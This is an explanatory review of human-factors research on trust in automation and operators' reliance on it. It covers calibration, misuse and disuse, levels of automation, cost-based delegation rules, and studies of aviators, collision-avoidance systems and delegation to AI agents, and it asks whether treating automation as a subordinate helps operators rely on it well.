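# Trust in automation, and whether treating it as a subordinate helps operators rely on it well

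## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean?

Research on trust in automation is part of human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers ask why people use, ignore or override machines that do part of their work, and how designers and trainers can help them choose well. Automation is a machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person used to do. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, gives nearly the same definition and notes that what counts as automation changes over time. The electric starter motor counted when drivers still remembered the hand crank, but it no longer does. Autopilots and cruise control still count, as do AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions for a person.

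*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes a laboratory experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant and could hand control of the pump to an automatic controller. Each participant was an operator, the person who uses the automation and oversees it. Delegation is handing over the pump on one's own initiative. Reliance is leaving it with the controller or acting on the controller's output. The operator cannot be certain how the controller will behave, and if the pump runs too fast, liquid leaves the heater before it is hot enough and the batch is spoiled.

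### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. An operator would not need trust if they knew exactly what the controller would do or had nothing to lose.

Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The plant operator may believe that the controller has kept the flow steady all week, feel confident in it, intend to hand over the pump, and then do so. This sequence can stop at several points. An operator may trust the controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than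 it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether the operator relies on it.

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) compares Lee and See's definition of trust with that of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and so as an intention. Its example is a driver who claims to trust the car's navigation system but then stays on the usual road. The driver trusts the system by Lee and See's definition but not by Mayer's. In Wisniewski and colleagues' reconciliation of the two, people weigh how trustworthy a system seems against how risky the situation seems. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it affects what a study can show, since a questionnaire measures what the driver thinks of the system and a log of routes records what the driver did.

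People can rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought teaching assistants more credible than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody was watching. One admitted using it "way more than I probably should". Eight students' accounts of their own habits show that this happens, but not how common it is. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to language models, also cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on AI without changing how far they trusted it.

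Compliance means doing what an alarm or prompt calls for. Meyer, as summarised in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, contrasts compliance when an alarm sounds with reliance when it is silent, which is a narrower sense of reliance than the usual one. False alarms weaken compliance, and missed events weaken an operator's willingness to assume that all is well when the alarm is silent.

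### Three grounds for trust

Operators have to base their trust in a machine on something they know or assume about it. Lee and See, following Lee and Moray, sort this information into three categories.

Performance is what the machine achieves, now and in the past. The pump controller may have kept the flow within limits on every shift for a month. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. An operator may know that the controller reads a temperature sensor at the outlet and slows the pump when the reading falls. Purpose is what the designers built the machine to do. If they designed the controller for steady production, its good record there does not justify using it during cleaning or start-up.

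People use one basis for trust to draw conclusions about another. An operator who understands the sensor arrangement can predict that the controller will perform badly if the sensor sticks, even if that has never happened. An operator who had only seen the controller perform well for a month would have no such warning. Lee and See cite research on trust between people, which found that trust was fairly stable when it had several bases and fragile when it had only one. They suggest that this helps explain why trust in automation sometimes survives a failure and sometimes collapses.

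Purpose is the hardest heading to transfer from people to machines. Between people, it corresponds to goodwill, the sense that the other person is on one's side, but a pump controller has no goodwill. Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so operators who know those intentions can base their trust on them. They add that people may attribute motives to automation itself as it grows more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech.

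### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, where the operator leaves a task to automation when they should not. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and Lee and See report that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The system failed without any obvious signal, according to the National Research Council, and the crew did not monitor other position information that would have revealed the drift. Complacency means checking automation less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential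 benefit. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator with whatever duties remain. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad choice may stem from a bad choice by a designer or manager.

Correcting one fault can worsen the other. General warnings about a machine's mistakes may discourage misuse, but *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites research in which lower trust could lead people to avoid a system altogether. The field therefore usually aims for appropriate reliance, which means relying on automation when, and only when, doing so gives the better result.

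### Levels of automation

Leaving a task to a machine is rarely all or nothing. The best-known way of describing the steps in between is a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. Four of the higher levels, in the wording of the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) but applied to the pump, show how the operator's part shrinks:

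- At level 4 the controller suggests one pump setting.
- At level 5 it applies that setting if the operator approves.
- At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the setting, then applies it.
- At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of inattention. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the pump setting stays the same at level 5 but changes at level 6, so an operator at level 6 who never looked has still relied on the controller. Much of the middle of the scale is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task.

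The best level of automation depends on the task. In its 1997 study, the National Research Council guessed that most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or higher and a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1. A year later it added that the scale suits choosing decisions and actions better than gathering information, which can be automated separately. It also said that tasks with more uncertainty and risk should stay at lower levels. For example, passing an aircraft from one controller to the next has predictable consequences, while a pilot who is sent an instruction may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

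*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Here, an "operator" is a user who directs all the work and calls on the agent for support. At the other end of the scale, an observer can only monitor. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and applies stricter governance to the higher ones.

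### Calibration, overall and task by task

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the automation's capabilities and distrust when trust falls short of them. Most automation is better at some tasks than at others, so an operator can have the right level of trust overall and still rely on it badly.

Suppose a machine handles 100 cases and gets 90 right. It gets all 60 routine cases right and 30 of the 40 unusual ones. Its operator has seen the overall score and expects the machine to be right nine times in ten on both kinds of case.

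| Cases | Machine is right | Success rate | An expectation of 90 percent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 of 60 | 100 percent | too low |
| Unusual | 30 of 40 | 75 percent | too high |
| All | 90 of 100 | 90 percent | correct |

The operator's overall trust is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong for every case the machine handles. An operator guided only by this overall trust has no reason to check the unusual cases first, and so is likely to catch fewer errors. Suppose the operator has time to check 20 answers and a check always exposes an error. On average, checking 20 of the 100 cases at random will find two of the ten errors, while checking 20 of the unusual cases will find five. With time to check all 40 unusual cases, the operator would find all ten.

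It also affects who should do the work. Suppose the operator, working alone, would be right 85 percent of the time on both kinds of case. The machine does better overall, 90 to 85, so an operator who looked only at totals would leave everything to it. But if the machine takes the routine cases and the operator takes the unusual ones, the expected score is 60 plus 34, or 94. Knowing where the machine is weak helps little, though, unless the operator can tell an unusual case from a routine one before knowing the answer.

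Lee and See use three terms for what this operator lacks. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust depends on a machine's particular functions or modes instead of the machine as a whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator who expected 92 percent on routine cases and 88 percent on unusual ones would show poor resolution, because they would have recognized that the machine does worse on unusual cases but badly underestimated how much worse.

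*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews work that uses a stricter standard, defining appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts all 100 answers has over-relied ten times, even though 90 of the answers are right. Knowing that the 40 unusual cases are risky would not be enough either, because the operator would still have to find the ten wrong answers among them. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measuring trust does not show whether reliance is appropriate. Only 22 of the 729 results from their search met their criteria, which included objective measures of appropriate reliance. Of those 22 studies, 20 used novices, so there is little evidence about people who oversee such systems for a living.

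### The proposal

Supervisors of junior staff face much the same problem, because they depend on people who are good at some tasks and poor at others, and they answer for the result. One response to misuse and disuse, the subordinate frame, is to present automation to its operator as a capable junior who takes instructions and whose work the operator answers for. The idea dates back to at least 1997, when the National Research Council listed making the operator a supervisor of subordinate control systems among the possible meanings of "human-centered automation". The frame requires more than a role label, which is a word such as "tool", "employee" or "teammate" attached to a machine whose behaviour stays the same.

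The pasteurization experiment gives some reason to think that such framing could matter. In one condition, participants believed they could delegate the pump to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran it. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to this supposed colleague, but not to the automation. Trust in the partner predicted delegation more strongly when participants knew the partner was automation. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but bear it alone with a machine. The supposed colleague was a peer, though, so the experiment doesn't show how people would delegate to a subordinate.

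The proposal can be written as three premises about operators and supervisors and a fourth that draws on them:

1. Operators accept automation that helps them.
2. Using automation teaches operators its strengths and weaknesses.
3. Supervisors expect subordinates to have weaknesses and work around them.
4. Operators who see automation as a subordinate should therefore tolerate its faults without trusting it blindly.

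The conclusion holds only if habits formed with junior staff carry over to machines, and if people who tolerate mistakes still check for them. The second condition is not obvious, since a supervisor who no longer minds a subordinate's mistakes may also have stopped looking for them.

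## When do operators hand a task to automation?

The proposal's first premise is that operators accept automation that helps them. A machine can make fewer mistakes than its operator and still not be worth using, because someone has to set it up, watch it and take over when it fails. Operators also have to judge whether it is worth using without knowing the true error rates, including their own.

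### An expected-cost rule

Under a simple rule, operators measure errors and effort on the same scale and hand over a task when the expected total is lower with automatic control than with manual control. The expected harm from errors is their probability multiplied by the damage they do. Manual control adds the effort of doing the work, while automatic control adds overhead, the work of setting up the machine and watching it.

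Suppose each spoiled batch at the pasteurization plant is a loss of 100 units. An operator who runs the pump by hand spoils 15 percent of batches, for an average loss of 15 units a batch, and the effort adds another 4. The automatic controller spoils 10 percent, for an average loss of 10 units. Using the controller is therefore better only if its overhead is less than 9 units a batch.

| Control | Errors | Effort or overhead | Total |
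|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Automatic, low overhead | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Automatic, high overhead | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The break-even point is an overhead of 9. The operator should therefore hand over the pump if the overhead is 6 but keep it if the overhead is 10, even though the controller makes no more errors. Rejecting a more accurate machine is thus not always disuse, because the overhead may outweigh the gain in accuracy. A less accurate machine can also be worth using. For example, a controller with losses of 17 from errors would be worth having if its overhead were only 1, because the total would be 18.

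Watching adds to this sum, but it also prevents errors. Suppose watching accounts for 4 of the 6 units of overhead, and errors would add 18 units instead of 10 if nobody watched. The total for the unwatched controller would then be 18 plus 2, or 20, which is more than the total for manual control. Handing over the pump would be right only if the operator kept watching it.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used expected values to work out whether a person or a machine should handle a simple failure-detection task. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, point out that such calculations can guide designers but do not describe how people actually choose.

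### Trust and self-confidence

Because operators cannot look up the numbers in the table, they have to go by their trust in the machine and their self-confidence, which is how well they think they would do the task themselves. If effort and overhead are about equal, the rule simplifies to comparing trust with self-confidence.

In Lee and Moray's (1994) *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, operators of a simulated pasteurization plant chose between automatic and manual control. They also rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. They generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not. They seldom used automatic control for only part of a trial. Gao and Lee add that the choice depended on which mode the operator had been using and on a personal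 bias toward one mode.

Trust alone did not predict automation use well in an experiment by Lee and Moray with 18 people. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists three correlations between trust and use from that experiment, all between −0.17 and −0.23. If anything, operators who trusted the automatic controllers more used them less, but with so few people, correlations of that size could easily be chance. A weak correlation is unsurprising if self-confidence also affects use, because an operator may trust the controller a good deal but trust their own manual control even more.

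According to Patton's summary of Riley's experiments with students and pilots, people's confidence in their own ability influenced whether they used automation, but it did not accurately reflect their skill. Their accuracy in manual control did not correlate with use, and task difficulty did not seem to matter either. The experiments also examined risk, workload and the automation's reliability, but Patton cautions that Riley changed many things at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence use, but that these factors interact and people differ so much that use is difficult to predict. Riley (1995), in *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, told flight deck designers that they need to understand how pilots decide whether to use automation, because the resulting problems can be "relatively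 subtle yet severe".

Patton returned to these questions with about 150 undergraduates in a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen a truck slowly filled with packages, and participants had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half they matched package codes. Patton made some codes harder to match by using letters that looked alike. An automatic alert could tell participants when to dispatch the truck, but in every 15 trucks it missed one and gave a false alarm for another. After trying the task with and without the alert, participants decided whether to have it on for the next block. They made this decision once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

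The hard codes lowered accuracy on both tasks, and participants rated them as more work. Yet participants were not significantly more likely to choose the alert, which 60 and 55 percent chose in the two conditions. Their self-confidence also did not change significantly, although they dispatched fewer trucks on time. This agrees with Riley's finding that people respond to how well they think they are doing.

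Participants who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others. Those who chose it once and those who chose it both times did not differ in trust, but they did differ in self-confidence, which was highest among participants who never chose the alert and lowest among those who always did. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed among all three groups. Patton collected these ratings after participants had made their choice and finished the block, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done.

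People who began by doing the task by hand were more likely to choose the alert later than people who began with it on. Patton had predicted the opposite, expecting familiarity with the automation to encourage its use. Perhaps those who started by hand knew better how much effort the task took without help. In two later experiments, participants looked for hostile ships. Patton found that their use of automation did differ between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels, and that their perceived workload influenced their choice. Difficulty may affect delegation only once it is great enough for people to notice.

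### Why operators switch late

If operators simply compared trust with self-confidence at every moment, they would change modes whenever the balance tipped. Real operators are slower than that. Gao and Lee explain the delay with a mathematical model based on decision field theory, an account of how people's preferences build up over time before they make a choice. Their version has four steps:

1. The operator forms a belief about how capable the automation is and another about their own capability. Each belief moves toward the truth when the operator can observe performance, and moves faster if the display is clear.
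2. Trust follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control, both with a lag.
3. Preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence.
4. The operator changes modes only when this preference passes a threshold. An operator using automation keeps it until preference falls below minus the threshold, and one working by hand keeps going until preference rises above plus the threshold.

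The lag comes from an equation that mixes old trust with new evidence:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief + random variation

Here *s* is the weight on new evidence. When *s* is 0, experience has no effect, and when it is 1, there is no lag. Gao and Lee set *s* at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.27 to match the behaviour of people running a pasteurization plant.

Suppose these values hold, there is no random variation, and the operator knows exactly how capable each mode is. While the controller outperforms the operator by 0.6 on the model's scale, preference settles at 0.6. Then a fault makes the controller worse than the operator by 0.6. Preference falls to 0 at the next step and −0.3 at the one after, when the operator takes over. A milder fault that left the controller worse by only 0.2 would lower preference toward −0.2, short of the −0.27 needed for a takeover. The operator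 would keep using the controller until random variation or a larger fault led them to switch.

Some reluctance to switch is sensible, because changing modes takes effort and an operator who reacted to every fluctuation would have little time for other work. Gao and Lee associate higher thresholds for switching with important, complex or risky decisions, which people deliberate over for longer. But the same reluctance can keep operators using automation after it has become worse (misuse) or working manually after it has recovered (disuse).

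They compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant over three days. Each four-minute trial began under automatic control, which participants could switch off at any time. Faults of growing size affected either the automatic or the manual controls. Most people spent either all or none of a trial in automatic mode. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions. With the threshold set to zero, simulated operators kept switching modes, and the fit in one condition fell from 79 to 6 percent. With a threshold of about 0.7, their first decision became permanent and the fit was 4 percent.

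This is good evidence that something like a threshold affected operators' decisions in that plant. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for values that fitted the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test and that the model needs data from other tasks. They also reduce a machine's capability to a single number, which would not capture an operator who trusts the machine with routine batches but not with start-up.

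The model also gives a curve for how likely its simulated operators are to use automation. When trust and self-confidence are equal, the probability is about 61 percent, which reflects a slight bias toward automatic control. It rises to about 95 percent when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.5 and falls to about 11 percent when self-confidence exceeds trust by the same amount. A modest change in either attitude can therefore change what an operator does near the middle of the curve, but it makes little difference at the ends.

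Whether operators return to automation also depends on whether they can observe its performance while they aren't using it. An air traffic controller can still watch how well a radar works while ignoring its information, but someone who sorts photocopies by hand learns nothing about the machine's automatic sorter. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators stopped using both kinds of automation at the same rate after a fault, but when the fault ended, they returned sooner to the kind they could still observe. This may help explain why trust recovered slowly in some experiments and quickly in others. It also means that operators who switch a machine off can leave it off regardless of how well it now works.

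### What Army aviators did

Much of this evidence comes from students and simulated factories, but *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes on a computer simulation, tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring systems at the same time. Automation was available for all four tasks. It was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

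Aviators could switch on the automation for a task whenever they liked, which Ranes and colleagues counted as delegation. If performance on a task dropped below a set level, a prompt appeared, and switching on the automation in response counted as compliance. The researchers measured reliance as the time the automation stayed on. Before the trials the aviators answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in the system they had just used.

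Aviators who generally trusted automation also tended to trust this system, but neither kind of trust predicted whether they delegated, complied or left the automation on. Whether the automation was 70 or 90 percent reliable also made no significant difference to use. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. They may also have had trouble telling the two apart in five minutes while doing four things at once.

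The type of task did predict delegation. There were 68 trials in all, and the numbers in which aviators switched on the automation unprompted differed sharply by task:

| Task | Trials with delegation, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 |
| Tracking | 51 |
| Communications | 25 |
| System monitoring | 24 |

Resource management and tracking take a lot of effort to control manually because they require continual small adjustments. Automating them therefore saves the operator more effort than automating communications or system monitoring, which need attention only now and then.

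Compliance did not depend on the type of task, but aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Their workload ratings averaged about 21 when they followed prompts and 16 when they did not. Someone who is already struggling may have little attention left to judge whether the prompt is right.

Delegation also predicted sustained use better than compliance did, with coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep using automation they have chosen for themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment's design may explain some of the difference. Aviators could delegate from the start of a trial, whereas a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, leaving the automation less time to run.

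Using the automation more was associated with better performance, with about one more point in the task score for each extra 10 percent of task time it was on. But it did not make the work feel easier, and Ranes and colleagues think this is because the aviators kept monitoring it. If so, the aviators still had the overhead described in the cost rule. Automation can improve the result without making the operator's work much easier, which complicates the premise that people accept what helps them.

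The sample is too small to show that trust has no effect on use. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so the study would probably have missed a weak or moderate link. The effects of task type were large enough to detect. The simulation also put no aviator in danger, and the definition of trust includes the possibility of harm. The results are compatible with Lee and Moray's, but the study did not measure self-confidence, so it could not test the comparison that mattered most in their experiment.

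### Why pilots accept a system that takes the controls

In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, Auto-GCAS rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control. The pilot may be disoriented or unconscious at that moment, so pilots decide in advance whether to let the system take over, by leaving it on or switching it off.

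Auto-GCAS is attractive by the cost rule, even though automation that takes the controls from a pilot might seem the hardest kind to accept. It requires almost no effort in flight, and the accident it prevents is usually fatal. Its main drawback would be unnecessary pull-ups, which could spoil a manoeuvre or endanger the aircraft during low flying or combat. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment when recovery is still possible, by which time an alert pilot would normally have acted.

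In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons and colleagues (2016) examined what test pilots' trust in the system depended on. They pointed to the absence of nuisance activations, a recovery manoeuvre that resembled what pilots would do themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. All three give a pilot reason to expect the system to intervene only when it should. The case fits the premise that operators accept automation that helps them, and suggests that it has to help without interfering much. The study cannot show how much each feature mattered, because no group of pilots flew a version with frequent false activations. Test pilots also know far more about such a system than most operators know about theirs.

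### What people delegate to AI

With AI agents, people who have never trained as operators can also choose whether to hand a task to automation. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 everyday and work tasks, from adjusting the heating to getting support in emotional distress. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they were asked to imagine an AI system that could do all of it and say how much of it they would want the system to do.

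People wanted more automation for communication and travel, and less for mental health, physical health and professional work. They also wanted more when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted less when they feared that life would be less fulfilling without the activity. The cost rule as stated above doesn't account for that last result, because it treats effort only as something to avoid, whereas people who value doing a task lose something by handing it over. Privacy worries varied a good deal between areas of life, but after controlling for the other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no link between these worries and how much automation people wanted.

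Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. Of the answers that Wheeler and colleagues could classify, about 66 percent asked for help or collaboration and 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task itself, with some asking for both. Only about 9 percent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did, though others may have taken that right for granted.

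The survey recorded what people said they wanted from imaginary systems, so it does not show whether they would hand over the tasks in practice. Respondents also gave their trust ratings and preferences in one sitting, so general enthusiasm for AI could have raised both, even though the analysis adjusted for attitudes to AI.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared what people said about delegation with what they did. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent on a data-science assignment that a company had used in hiring. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that did not record who had left. Beforehand, participants rated how much control they kept when working with AI, on a five-point scale from full delegation to full human involvement. Researchers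 later rated each session on the same scale.

The 12 participants with less data-science expertise had rated their involvement about one point higher, on average, than the researchers did after observing them. Seven of them overstated their involvement and none understated it. The eight experts' ratings were much closer on average, although some were too high and others too low. Part of the gap may reflect the task rather than a mistaken view of themselves, because the question asked about people's usual work and the assignment was unfamiliar to many of them. One trusting expert, for example, said that an unfamiliar dataset required a more hands-on start than daily work did.

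The least trusting participant, a designer with little data-science experience, still relied on the agent. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," this person said. "But I need to." Lee and Moray's comparison explains this, since low trust does not prevent delegation when self-confidence is even lower. Across the group, people who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the finished product, but the product was no better. Participants who left more to the agent completed more of the assignment but understood less of it. Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is appropriate for a sample of 20 people from one company.

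In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied delegation in a trivia competition. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, chose AI agents as teammates and played 24 matches. In one part of the game, any teammate could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and shut it out of the question. Teams could not check an AI's answer in advance, but between questions they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted was therefore a decision to let it act on its own.

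An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team muted it. Teams also muted agents more often on topics where they tended to do poorly, such as music and spatial reasoning. A single bad mistake could be enough to make a team want its agent muted. One team asked to have its agent muted immediately after it interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90 percent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

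Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout. The teams achieved 79 percent of the gain possible for a team that knew every question and answer in advance. But they muted at the best moment only 9 percent of the time, and 73 percent of their decisions came too late. Gao and Lee's threshold would produce this kind of delay. The other 18 percent came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game, and because muting was permanent, the agent could not regain the team's trust.

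The agents in the tournament ran on older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from about 30 to 80 percent. People would presumably mute stronger agents less often, so the muting rates are out of date. But it may still be just as hard to decide when to mute an agent based on a short run of right and wrong answers.

Self-confidence also mattered in the tournament. In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestions. When they had no answer or little confidence in one, they adopted an AI answer 96 percent of the time. They were taking advice rather than delegating, since they saw the suggestions before deciding whether to use one, but they made the same comparison between the machine and themselves.

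### Where trust does predict behaviour

The Army result is less unusual than it may look. Patton reviewed 14 articles that measured both people's stated trust and their use of automation or agreement with it. The average correlation was about 0.15, so trust accounted for roughly 2 percent of the variation in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from one of Muir and Moray's experiments, which had only six participants, so it is weak evidence of how strong the link can be in general.

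Trust predicts delegation better when researchers compare it with self-confidence, as Lee and Moray did. Low trust also tells us more about use than high trust does. In Patton's warehouse, the people who never switched on the alert were those with low trust in it, while those who trusted it more might use it once or twice. Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's argument that the link between trust and use weakens when people cannot tell how much a machine is helping or have little freedom to refuse it. The inexperienced designer in Ma and colleagues' study could in principle refuse the agent, but would have had trouble doing the assignment without it. Trust also seems more closely related to how often people look at the automation than to whether they use it. In a handful of studies, people who trusted it more looked at it less.

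An operator who is overloaded, or who cannot do the task alone, will probably hand it over whether or not they think of the machine as a subordinate. Thinking of it that way is more likely to affect the decision when the operator could do the task alone and is free to choose. Even then, it might lower the operator's trust in the machine and raise their self-confidence without any gain in skill. Both changes would make the operator less likely to hand over a task, including one that the machine does better.

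## How do operators learn what automation does well and badly?

An operator who hands over a task can watch how well the machine does it. The proposal to treat automation as a subordinate assumes that operators learn the machine's strengths and weaknesses this way. Experience does change how much people trust a machine, but an operator can learn how often it fails without learning in which situations it fails.

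### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked how participants' trust in automation changed from trial to trial. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the experiment, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

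Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation that shares its title with the 1994 paper, found that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray therefore modeled each trust rating as depending partly on the one before, much like the lag in Gao and Lee's later model. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, who review this work, report, however, that trust recovered shortly after the faults.

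A large fall after one failure and a small rise after each success can look like an overreaction. One way to judge is to compare operators with a simple Bayesian learner, an imaginary person who revises an estimate exactly as the rules of probability require. Such a learner can represent an opinion held in advance as a number of imagined successes and failures. With an even prior of one imagined success and one imagined failure, the estimate is:

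expected reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

| Observed record | Calculation | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 21 ÷ 22 | 0.95 |
| 21 successes | 22 ÷ 23 | 0.96 |
| 20 successes, 1 failure | 21 ÷ 23 | 0.91 |
| 41 successes, 1 failure | 42 ÷ 44 | 0.95 |

After 20 successes, another success raises the learner's estimate of the machine's reliability by only 0.002, while a failure lowers it by 0.042, about 21 times as much. After that failure, it takes 21 more successes to bring the estimate back to its earlier level. We should therefore expect a sensible operator's trust in a reliable machine to fall sharply and recover slowly, and this pattern is not in itself a sign of prejudice against the machine.

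The comparison cannot show whether the ratings in Lee and Moray's plant fell too far, because ratings on a ten-point scale are not probabilities. The formula also holds only if the machine's reliability never changes. An operator who thinks a pump has just broken should lower their estimate by much more than 0.04, and may be right to raise it quickly once the pump works again.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, made a more direct comparison by asking for beliefs as percentages. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, with ten trials of each: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right on 30 percent of the grammar trials, 60 percent of the travel trials and 90 percent of the picture trials. On each trial,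 participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one, then used the replies to work out how much each person should change their estimate. People who expected to change their minds a lot had weak prior beliefs, so the formula requires larger changes from them. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have. At that rate, a failure after 20 successes would lower the estimate from 0.95 to 0.93 instead of 0.91.

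Some people answered the hypothetical questions inconsistently, and the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. Looser rules gave almost the same result. Slow updating leaves people with much of their first impression after ten trials, but it does little harm over hundreds of trials with an unchanging machine.

### From one function to another

Operators also have to decide how widely to apply what they learn about one part of a system. In two experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996, operators of a simulated process-control plant based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. When operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust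 did not spread to an independent component or to other systems.

It was reasonable for operators' distrust to spread between functions of one pump but not between pumps, because two functions of one pump may share a fault while two separate machines probably don't. The finding also shows that operators can trust some parts of a plant more than others, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. But the operators distinguished between machines rather than between functions of the same machine. If a pump controller measured flow badly but set the pump speed well, distrust of the first function could lead an operator to stop using the second.

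Muir and Moray also found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions. This fits poorly with the idea that operators learn well by using automation, but doesn't refute it. Operators would have had no reason to change their ratings if they had judged the automation correctly at the start, or if they had learned nothing.

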